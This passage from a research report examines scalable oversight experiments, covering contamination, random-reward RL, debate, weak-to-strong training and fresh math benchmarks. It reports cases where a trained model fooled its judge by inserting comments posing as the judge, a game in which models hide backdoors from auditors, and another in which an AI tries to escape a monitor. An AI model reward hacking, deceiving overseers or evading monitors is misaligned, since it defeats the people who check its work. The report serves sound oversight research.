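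*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a more specific account of why ability might matter. As later work summarises it, random rewards do harm when wrong answers are rewarded by chance. A better model is harmed less because it gives fewer wrong answers. If it gets seven of eight right, for example, only one wrong answer can be rewarded. The paper disputes that clipping explains the gains, since it found that performance could improve whether the model's answers became more or less varied. It considers its training problems new to Qwen2.5-Math because the datasets aren't among the sources that Alibaba lists. There was little other evidence to check because the model's training data is private.

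### Olmo 3 RL-Zero

Ettinger and colleagues designed part of the Olmo 3 release for experiments like these. In *RL-Zero* training, reinforcement learning starts from the base model, without instruction tuning first. Researchers had mostly compared such methods on models with private pretraining or midtraining data. Ai2 warns that leaked test questions in that data can make spurious rewards work as well as true ones. It also warns that fixing a poor prompt format can matter more than the reinforcement learning itself.

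Ai2 therefore published the problems, the training code and a family of models trained on mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general chat, or a mixture of all four. It also removed problems from the reinforcement learning set, Dolci RL-Zero, if they overlapped with Olmo 3's pretraining or midtraining data. Filters for test questions don't catch this overlap. A model that memorised a training problem earlier can earn its reward by recalling the answer, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen recall even if the final test were uncontaminated.

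Olmo 3 is a much better starting point for a supervision experiment than Qwen2.5-Math. An experimenter can replace the correct rewards with a weak overseer's judgements, run a random-reward version for comparison, and search the training text if the random version improves. Ai2 describes its filtering as a guarantee against leakage, but that claim is too strong if the filter catches only close copies. Olmo 3 was also trained heavily on problems modelled on MATH during midtraining, so random rewards could still bring out ability it gained there.

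### Random rewards on OLMo checkpoints

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from different points in pretraining and midtraining instead of comparing finished models. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on newly generated GSM8K-style word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

They also proved that random rewards can't leak the answers. If each reward R is an independent coin toss and C is whether the answer was correct, then

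I(R; C | H, X) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, H is the training so far, and X is the problem. Changing the answer key would not change the training, because no step uses the key.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped, with average gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model started at 2.5%, and correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards only 4.3. Just 5 billion tokens into midtraining, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

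The eight runs in that average varied widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. The effect also appeared and disappeared during midtraining. Across 12 checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw little effect when they trained the finished OLMo 2, although they also used a different test.

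Olmo 3 7B showed a similar pattern, with large gains from random rewards coming later in midtraining. In SmolLM2, a smaller model, random rewards had only a weak effect throughout. Mao and colleagues also cite Clay and colleagues (2026), who found that Olmo 3 got worse under random rewards, so the result for Olmo 3 seems to depend on the checkpoint, the training problems or both.

The next experiment tested whether a better model gains more only because it writes better answers. The team took the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Each wrote a set of answers, and the team assigned random rewards to them. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets, 16 times each, with the same rewards.

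| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Start (%) | Best final score (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Midtraining checkpoint | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Midtraining checkpoint | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

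The midtraining checkpoint gained more from both sets. Luck in the rewards can't explain this, because the same wrong answers earned rewards in each pair. Something about the model being trained must have mattered, as well as the quality of the answers. The first comparison depends mostly on a single run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and contributes 66.5 / 16 ≈ 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The second comparison is more reliable, since its best run contributes only 2.7 of the 13.7 points.

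In another test, the team replaced the training questions with random tokens. A later midtraining checkpoint started at 20.5% on the real test problems. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have been recalling answers to training questions, because the prompts contained no questions. The instruction alone seems to have brought out a way of answering that training could strengthen.

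Leakage therefore can't be the whole explanation for gains from random rewards. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some problems generated from templates might still have been in the training data, but a few accidental matches could hardly produce gains of 50 points. They also acknowledge that the improvement may be shallow, and that the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already work out. That would be as much of a problem for an oversight experiment as leakage, because in both cases the overseer taught the model nothing about which answers are right.

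### What the open data and checkpoints settled

The original experiments needed another model family to compare with Qwen, but its training data didn't have to be open. Llama served the same purpose as OLMo 2, and its data is private. Shao and colleagues hoped that OLMo's public training text would help others trace where such behaviour comes from, but the later studies relied on how OLMo behaves and on its checkpoints.

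The checkpoints let Mao and colleagues compare stages of training while keeping the model's size and design fixed, which is impossible when comparing Qwen with OLMo. They found that the large response to random rewards first appeared within 5 billion tokens of midtraining, about 0.1% of the tokens the model had been trained on by then. That text is public, so a researcher could repeat this short stretch of training without the math exercises and check whether the effect disappears.

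No one knows how much of Qwen's 21.4-point gain came from memorised answers. The partial-question tests leave little doubt that Qwen was trained on much of MATH-500, but only Alibaba could train the same model without it. Researchers could add MATH-500 to the midtraining data of one copy of OLMo but not another, then train both with random rewards. If only the first copy improved, that would show that leaked answers can cause the gain, but not that they did so in Qwen.

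While the question remains open, experimenters can still protect their own results. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 conference recommends running random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control, which is possible with any model whose weights are available. The control is needed even when a search of the training text finds no contamination, since OLMo 2 improved on problems written for the experiment. Because results vary so much, the control needs several runs, and the experimenter should compare averages. Picking the best run by its test score would use the answer key in an experiment meant to do without it.

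## Whether oversight results on weaker models hold for stronger ones

An experimenter can search the training text, run a random-reward control and still end up with a result about two fairly weak models. Researchers want scalable oversight for models stronger than today's best, so the result is useful only if it carries over to them. Experiments with small models in both roles rely on some version of this argument:

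1. How well oversight works depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the subject model, not on how able either of them is.
2. Experimenters can recreate that gap with fully open models, for example by having Ai2's small Olmicro judge the largest K2-Horizon.
3. Findings about the gap therefore hold for stronger pairs with the same gap.

The third step follows from the first two. The second is mostly true. The first is false as stated, but a narrower version fits the evidence better.

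### Is the gap all that matters?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as models improve. They had language models play four games between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers look for the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters' answers. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

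The team turned the win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess, with separate ratings for each model as overseer and as opponent. If these are E_G and E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

For general ability, g, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In their model, skill at a game rises with general ability along a straight line, between a floor where a model can't play at all and a ceiling where it can't improve. If the lines have slopes m_G and m_H, the overseer's advantage is

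E_G − E_H = constant + m_G × (g_G − g_H) + (m_G − m_H) × g_H

The middle term depends only on the gap. The last term depends on the subject model's ability and disappears only if the slopes are equal. Suppose the overseer's slope is 0.5, the subject's is 1, and each is equally likely to win. If both models then improve by 400 points, the gap stays the same, but the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slopes were swapped, that chance would rise to 76%.

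The slopes differed in all four games.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Subject model's rating | Estimated success at a 400-point gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the subject's | Rises | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4 |

If these trends hold, a debate experiment on weak models would underestimate how well debate works for stronger models with the same gap, while an experiment on finding backdoors in weak models would overestimate how well auditing works for stronger ones.

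The success rates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. A judge who guesses wins a debate half the time, which makes the success rate for debate less impressive. The trends come from models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the games used math problems. Within debate, the judges' results improved with general ability on three sets of questions but stayed mostly flat on a fourth.

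In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters improve. They would have counted a significant advantage over the judge answering alone as strong evidence for debate, but they did not find one.

The 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues allow a simpler check of the first premise. The table compares the gap between debater and judge, measured by the share of problems each solves alone, with the gain from debate over consultancy. For a reviewed sample of debates, the last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself.

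| Debater and judge | Debater solves (%) | Judge solves (%) | Gap (points) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 or 14.0 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | 13.2 | −0.2 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 15.7 | 100 |
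| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 91 |

The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap, but debate clearly helped only the larger Qwen pair. The smaller Qwen pair has a wider gap and gained nothing from debate.

The results fit better with the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose, which are that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and that the judge checks the critic's points. The two pairs that didn't benefit met neither condition, since their critics were no better than the judges at spotting errors and the judges checked less when there was a critic. The checking rate of one judge, gpt-oss-20B, fell from 82% when only one side was presented to 31% in debates.

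These two conditions could serve as a narrower first premise, and experimenters can measure both on any pair of models. A finding stated in terms of these conditions is more likely to hold for stronger models than "debate adds 14 points", though it rests on only five pairs.

### Human and model overseers

Oversight results also depend on whether the overseer is a person or a model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge debates about ten little-known technologies. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

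| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The performance of Gemma, a small open-weight model, fell from fairly good to no better than guessing. An experimenter would have concluded that debate does harm if they had used only Gemma, and that it helps if they had used only people.

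The comparison isn't quite fair because the team recruited people so that about half held a false belief about the technology, while most of the models already knew the answers and had little room to improve. People also started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of their gain may be a return towards chance.

When Carro and colleagues instructed half of the model judges to hold the false belief, the models also started near 50%, but the results were still mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. A small open model is therefore a doubtful substitute for a human overseer, even with the same debaters and questions.

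### Can fully open models recreate the gap?

An experimenter can easily find two models with a wide gap in capability, even within the K2-Horizon family, but the weaker model may be unable to judge at all, or the stronger one may be so good that it doesn't need judging.

An overseer at the floor Engels and colleagues describe can't follow the arguments, so an experiment on it measures only its incompetence. A model's ability to solve problems is a poor guide to whether it is above that floor. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles alone but made good use of a critic, whereas Qwen3-4B solved half of its programming problems but didn't make good use of one. Before using Olmicro as a judge, an experimenter should therefore tune it to follow instructions and test whether it can tell correct solutions from flawed ones.

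The problems may also be too easy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to choose a side on a sample of GSM8K, argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, which leaves an overseer few errors to catch. Recchia and colleagues write in *FindTheFlaws* that school math is arguably unrepresentative of the problems for which people will need oversight. They also expect that the benefit of stronger debaters may not hold on harder problems. A debater might recognise the right answer without being able to explain why it is right, and then do better by defending a wrong answer that is easier to argue for.

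Two recent experiments on training with debate suggest how much difficulty might matter. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to the AIME. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67% of the test problems, judged the answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and training on the correct answers.

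In a similar experiment on MATH with an open-weight Qwen3 model, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind team points out that the Qwen model could already solve most of MATH before training. It suspects this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it artificially weak.

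If difficulty explains the different outcomes, an experimenter who moved from MATH to harder problems could reach the opposite conclusion about whether the critic protects the judge. But the DeepMind team also limited the critic to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, long critiques won almost every time, so the debate rules may explain the difference instead.

The DeepMind experiment also shows that the best method can change with the gap. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, letting the first model answer the critic kept the judge reliable for longer. With the normal judge, this extra round didn't help. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds added almost nothing, but this may hold only for judges fairly close to the debaters in ability.

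### Subject models that are too weak to deceive

An overseer may succeed only because the subject model is bad at deception. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models got past the weakest auditors only slightly more than half the time. Stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. Engels and colleagues admit that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person.

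Most experiments tell the subject model to deceive, and current models can be clumsy at it. When the DeepMind team told its model to give wrong answers, the model sometimes wrote remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, rely on the assumption that models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well.

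*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue most persuasively for positions they hold. The paper presents this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That may be true of current models, but a model with more practice at arguing for falsehoods could become just as persuasive when arguing for positions it doesn't hold.

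Training can produce deception that instructions don't. When the DeepMind team trained its model without a critic, the model began to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. This happened without any increase in the model's size, so researchers can study this kind of behaviour in fully open models.

Experiments on weaker models are better at revealing weaknesses in an oversight method than at showing that it is secure. If a small open model can fool an overseer, a stronger one probably can too, unless the overseer also improves. A small model's failure to fool the overseer is much weaker evidence that the overseer is safe, because some behaviour may appear only in more capable models. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for studying frontier systems.

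### Weak-to-strong training in larger models

In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), training GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor often brought it close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. Most open replications have covered a much narrower gap between supervisor and student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the same tasks. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, while the students averaged 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels and 86.3% after training on correct labels. The performance gap recovered was therefore 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46.

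Part of that gain came from what the student already knew. It was right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. The supervisor also contributed knowledge that training on correct labels did not bring out, since the student was right on 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right. Students gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes.

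The supervisor may contribute less as students improve, because it will know less that they don't. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues similarly say that as models become more capable, people get less of an advantage from knowing things the models don't. Testing a method on a weak supervisor and student can therefore make it look better than it would be with a student that knows nearly everything its supervisor does.

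Some methods also work more consistently across models than others. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) compares ways of scoring how far the student's predictions are from its supervisor's. It reports that its preferred score had only a slight advantage on Pythia, and suggests that Pythia models give cleaner labels because they are more capable than the GPT-2 models it also tested. If so, even a small increase in ability reduced the benefit.

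In the most direct test of transfer so far, the automated researchers' best method produced no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic, those researchers had spent 800 hours in total on one pair of Qwen models, so the method may have worked partly because of quirks of that pair. This one early trial doesn't show that weak-to-strong methods in general fail on stronger models.

*Trust Functions* (2026) gives more hopeful results across several model families and sizes. The method trains a filter on exam questions with known answers. The filter uses the supervisor's internal activity to estimate which of the supervisor's labels are right, and the student trains only on the labels the filter rates most likely to be right. In five of eight settings, the student's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of training on correct labels, and in one they were better.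 All the tests were multiple choice, so the method may not work as well when a student has to write out a mathematical solution.

### Mistakes that overseer and subject share

An overseer is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the subject model. Goel and colleagues start from a measure called error consistency. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen if their mistakes were independent:

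k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose an overseer is right on 60% of a set of questions with two possible answers, and a subject model is right on 80%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the questions, and the overseer would share 40% of the subject's errors. If they instead agree on 70%, k is (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.32. Both models are then wrong on 15% of the questions, so the overseer shares three quarters of the subject's errors. Working alone, it would miss almost twice as many errors as in the independent case, although neither model's accuracy has changed. This is another reason why the gap in ability can't be all that matters.

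Goel and colleagues extended the measure so that it no longer counts two different wrong answers as agreement and includes the probability each model assigns to each answer. They had nine models judge answers to questions from a difficult general exam, and found that the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

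Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of two kinds of automated judge remained correlated even with more expensive versions of the models. If the trend continues, experiments on weaker models will underestimate how often strong overseers miss strong models' errors. But Goel and colleagues measured the trend among models of similar accuracy, and it may be weaker between an overseer and a much more capable subject.

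### Models trained on the same text

Two models from one fully open family may share even more mistakes, because they often learn from the same text. Shared training data is therefore a drawback in an oversight experiment, though it makes the effect of model size easier to isolate. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) chose Pythia, whose models all had identical training data, partly for that reason.

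The larger model usually memorises more of any leaked problems, so the subject may have memorised most of the answers that the overseer has, along with others.

Wrong answers in the shared text could do more harm. If the overseer and the subject both learned the same wrong solution from K2-Horizon's unchecked mathematics data, the overseer would approve it, and a critic from the same family might not flag it.

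The size of this effect is unclear because the studies of correlated errors don't separate shared training text from other causes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists shared training as one of several possible explanations and says that its data can't distinguish between them. Fully open models could help separate these causes. A researcher could compare the mistakes shared by two K2-Horizon models with those shared by a K2-Horizon model and an Olmo 3 model of similar accuracy, using problems that a search found in neither corpus.

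Using an overseer from another developer should reduce the problem without removing it. Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of judges suggest that variety helps. Discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different judges, but did not improve it in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

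### Oversight studies on fully open models

Few oversight experiments have used fully open models, and those found in a literature search were weak-to-strong experiments on Pythia. *EnsemW2S* (2024), which combines several weak supervisors, includes 12 pairs of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The student models scored between 46% and 61% on QuaRTz, a set of two-option science questions. Most of these scores are too close to the 50% expected from guessing to show much about supervision.

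*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* had somewhat clearer results. Its Pythia students did better with more capable supervisors, and in 10 of 12 settings they outperformed the supervisor that labelled their training data. It is unclear whether either team searched the Pile for the test questions it used, so neither study can count as contamination-checked.

The search found no debate, critique or weak-to-strong experiment on OLMo models. The closest work is the training with random rewards, which had no overseer, and Spiesberger and colleagues' study of reworded test problems, which included no standard math test.

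K2-Horizon is so new that other researchers have had little time to publish oversight experiments on it. Researchers have therefore made little use of the contamination check that makes fully open models attractive for this work, and no contamination-checked result on mathematics exists to compare with those from closed models.

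## Fresh and altered problems, and a design that combines them with checked open models

An experimenter who can't search a model's training text can still choose problems that the text is unlikely to contain. These can be problems written after the model's release, problems generated by a program, or old problems with new wording or numbers. All three approaches tend to change the problems' difficulty too, which makes the results hard to compare with those on older tests. Experiments on fully open models can help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having seen the problems in training.

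### Problems newer than the model

*MathArena* reports tests of more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions, usually within hours or days of each contest. The team also used the results to look for leaks in older exams. Because the 2024 and 2025 AIME may differ in difficulty, they compared each model with students at the same rank in both years. Many models beat the 2024 score this comparison predicted, often by 10% to 20%, and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ beat it by about 40%. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest. The method assumes that an easier exam helps models as much as it helps students, but an error in that assumption alone could hardly explain why the discrepancy was so much larger on the AIME.

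A new exam can still contain old problems. A web search found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. For instance, the first AIME problem reduces to finding the number bases b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7, a question already posted on Quora. Most of the eight AIME problems were among the easier ones, so they had little effect on the overall results.

The cutoff date of a closed model is also uncertain, because the developer can update the model after the contest. *MathArena* considers a few days too short for such an update. An oversight study that runs for months leaves enough time for one, so the experimenter should record the model version and collect all the answers soon after the exam.

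Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, worked even faster. South Korea's university entrance exam is unusually secret, and its writers live in isolation for about 40 days beforehand. The team transcribed all 46 math questions within two hours of their release in November 2025 and tested 24 models that were already available. Given the questions as Korean text, GPT-5 Codex answered all of them correctly. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7, which corresponds to 44 of the 46 questions.

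Those models can't have memorised the exam, but an overseer checking gpt-oss-20B would have had only two mistakes to find. The 23 hardest questions, on which the models averaged 71%, would make a better test, though a very small one. GPT-5's score ranged from 82.6 to 100 depending on its reasoning settings. An experimenter who changes those settings between two sets of problems could easily mistake the resulting change in score for the effect of a leak.

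MathArena has since retired its contest tests because of saturation and concerns about contamination. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacements, which draw on new research papers. For ArXivMath, GPT-6 Astra turns a recent result into a question with a single answer, and a person reviews the question. Each monthly edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work, and the team retires it after three months. On the October 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8% and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 45.7%. At these scores, an overseer has more errors to catch than on the Korean exam.

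In a companion test, BrokenArXiv, models are told to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. One claim is that in some non-commutative group of odd order, two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. As part of its checking process, the team pairs each false claim with the corresponding true statement. An experimenter could give both to a debate judge as the two possible answers, although no one seems to have tried this.

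Scores on ArXivMath editions from before and after a model's release were almost always very consistent, which suggests that leaks had little effect. But the source papers are public, so the models must work without internet access. The questions may also be too hard for a fully open judge, and only 157 were active at the time of the paper.

### Problems written by a program

A program can produce as many problems as an experiment needs. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K's solutions and changes the rules of arithmetic. If + means multiplication, 123 + 10 is 1,230, and a model that repeats the usual answer of 133 is wrong. A random seed determines the problems, so other researchers can reproduce a test or generate a new one. The team made five sets of 405 problems with nine kinds of rule. Each model's scores varied little between sets, with a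 standard deviation of at most 2.9 points.

In the main version, models have to infer the rule from examples. With 512 examples, GPT-5 scored 87.7% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 51.3%. About 20% of the problems have the same answer under ordinary arithmetic, so a model can get those right without inferring the rule.

When a problem gives only a few examples, several rules may fit them, so the answer key can be disputed. When GPT-5 saw a single example, its score rose by as much as 59 points if the team also accepted answers based on another rule that fit. An overseer could therefore be marked wrong for approving a defensible answer. Giving at least 16 examples almost removes this problem, and stating the rule avoids it.

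Difficulty varies widely between rules. When told the rule and given 512 examples, Qwen2.5-72B scored 99.6% on one that replaces a number with a trigonometric value, but only 43.6% on one that converts the result to another number base. The altered rules also test whether a model can suppress a habit. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the operators with meaningless letters instead of swapping them, Qwen2.5-72B's score with eight examples rose from 28.8% to 96.4%. A low score on the swapped version therefore doesn't mean that the model's ordinary GSM8K score came from leaked answers.

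In an oversight experiment, the judge and the subject model might both revert to ordinary arithmetic and so make the same mistakes. Those shared mistakes would be little evidence of how they handle normal mathematics. The test also covers only arithmetic, as does RandomCalculation, the generator used in the dispute over random rewards.

### Old problems with new wording or numbers

*MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) adapts 121 olympiad-level problems that ask for an object with certain properties. One asks for an n × n matrix of rank at most 3, with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. A program can check any proposed matrix, and changing n gives a new version of the problem.

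To check for contamination, the team had GPT-4o reword the problems and compared 12 models' scores on both versions. Only o1-mini clearly did better on the original wording, by 4.0 ± 3.6 points. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46% (1 − 0.95^12), and o1-mini's result was not significant after correcting for this. The comparison is reassuring, but it can miss contamination if a model has memorised a problem's content and not just its wording.

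Changing the numbers in a problem makes a harder test. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 60.5% of the problems on average across their variations, but solved every variation of only 41.3%. Any model that makes occasional mistakes will score lower when it has to be right every time, so the drop needn't be due to memorisation. If its successes were independent, it would solve all four variations of a problem only 13% of the time (0.605^4). The actual figure of 41.3% is much higher, which suggests that it had a reliable method for many of the problems.

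Changing the numbers can also change a problem's difficulty. For n = 2, any matrix has rank at most 3, so the matrix problem becomes trivial, while a large n requires a long answer with more chances for mistakes. Lan and colleagues kept the new numbers close in size to the old ones and had five people compare the original and altered problems. The raters judged the two versions equally difficult in 93 of 100 pairs from GSM8K and 94 of 100 from MATH.

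Their results also show that memorization can be harder to detect when a model reasons before answering. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had trained on GSM8K's training problems, yet with full reasoning it scored 95.8% on them and 96.2% on versions with new numbers. When it had to answer immediately, it scored 42.3% on paraphrases with the original numbers and 33.2% on the versions with new numbers. A judge that gives a quick verdict may therefore benefit more from a leak than one that reasons at length. If a debate prompts the judge to reason more, the leak will affect the two conditions differently.

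Because OLMo models are known to have trained on the MATH training problems, Lan and colleagues could use them to confirm that their method detects real exposure. Without reasoning, OLMo 2 7B Instruct scored 14.3% on the original problems and 10.0% on the altered versions, and Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 22.1% and 17.0%. Olmo 3's training data also includes problems similar to those in MATH, so even the altered versions may have resembled some that it trained on.

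### A combined design

The following design was devised for this report and is not a published protocol. It uses open models to measure how leaks affect an oversight result, and fresh problems to test whether the result holds for closed models.

1. Choose an overseer and a subject model with public data from every training stage, such as the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Olmo 3. Run a pilot to check that the overseer can tell right solutions from wrong ones and that the subject model makes enough mistakes.
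2. Choose a large set of older problems. Search every stage of both models' training data, by wording and by meaning.
3. Sort the problems into those with no match, those with a semantic duplicate and those with an exact duplicate. Do this separately for each model, and record the number of copies, the training stage and whether the answer was included.
4. Have the overseer judge every problem alone and with the oversight method, using the same wording and reasoning limits. Calculate the oversight gain for each group.
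5. Divide the problems with no match into four random groups. In a further training run, give the first group to the overseer, the second to the subject model, the third to both and the fourth to neither. Mix the problems and their answers into ordinary text, then repeat step 4.
6. Repeat step 4 with a closed overseer and subject model. Test both pairs on the old problems and on fresh ones that are newer than all four models.

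The problems in step 2 should be hard enough that the model often gets them wrong. Olmo 3.1 Think solves 96% of MATH, which would leave an overseer little to correct. Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, looks more suitable. Lan and colleagues used 4,344 of its problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved about 24% of one half of them before any further training.

Step 5 is necessary because leaked problems may be easier or harder than the rest. People often copy standard exercises, but they also discuss famous hard problems. If the leaked problems are easier, even a judge that has memorised nothing will do better on them without a debate and have less to gain from one, which is the same pattern a leak would produce.

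Because the four groups are random, the effect of exposure on the oversight gain is

effect = (gain on inserted problems) − (gain on problems given to neither model)

The experimenter can calculate this separately for leaks to the overseer, to the subject model and to both. If the naturally leaked and clean problems in step 4 differ by much more than this, the extra difference probably comes from difficulty. It could also come from the number of copies, which should therefore be similar to the number the search found.

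Lan and colleagues have tested the training part of this step, though not with an overseer. They split Omni-MATH into two halves and trained Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each problem in one half. Accuracy rose on that half and stayed about the same on the other. They trained only a small set of added weights on a single GPU, so the step can be done with little compute. However, models tend to forget early leaks, so planting problems this late will probably exaggerate the effect of a leak early in pretraining.

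Testing the open pair on the fresh problems in step 6 links the two arms of the experiment. Without this test, the arms would differ in both models and problems. A slightly older closed model may be the better choice, because more problems will have appeared since its release. For example, a model from late 2025 predates all the 2026 contests. The AIME, HMMT and two other contests in *MathArena* had 130 short-answer problems in 2025, so a year's contests provide a modest but usable set.

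### How many problems it takes

Suppose a judge is right on 72% of problems alone and 82% with a debate. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the two conditions use separate problems, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the chosen error rates. The result is 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1476) / 0.01 ≈ 274. A common variant of the formula gives 277, so about 280 problems per group is a sensible target.

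Each year's AIME has 30 problems. With 30 problems per group, the experiment would detect this improvement only about 15% of the time. For the experiment to have 80% power, debate would have to raise the judge's accuracy from 72% to about 97%.

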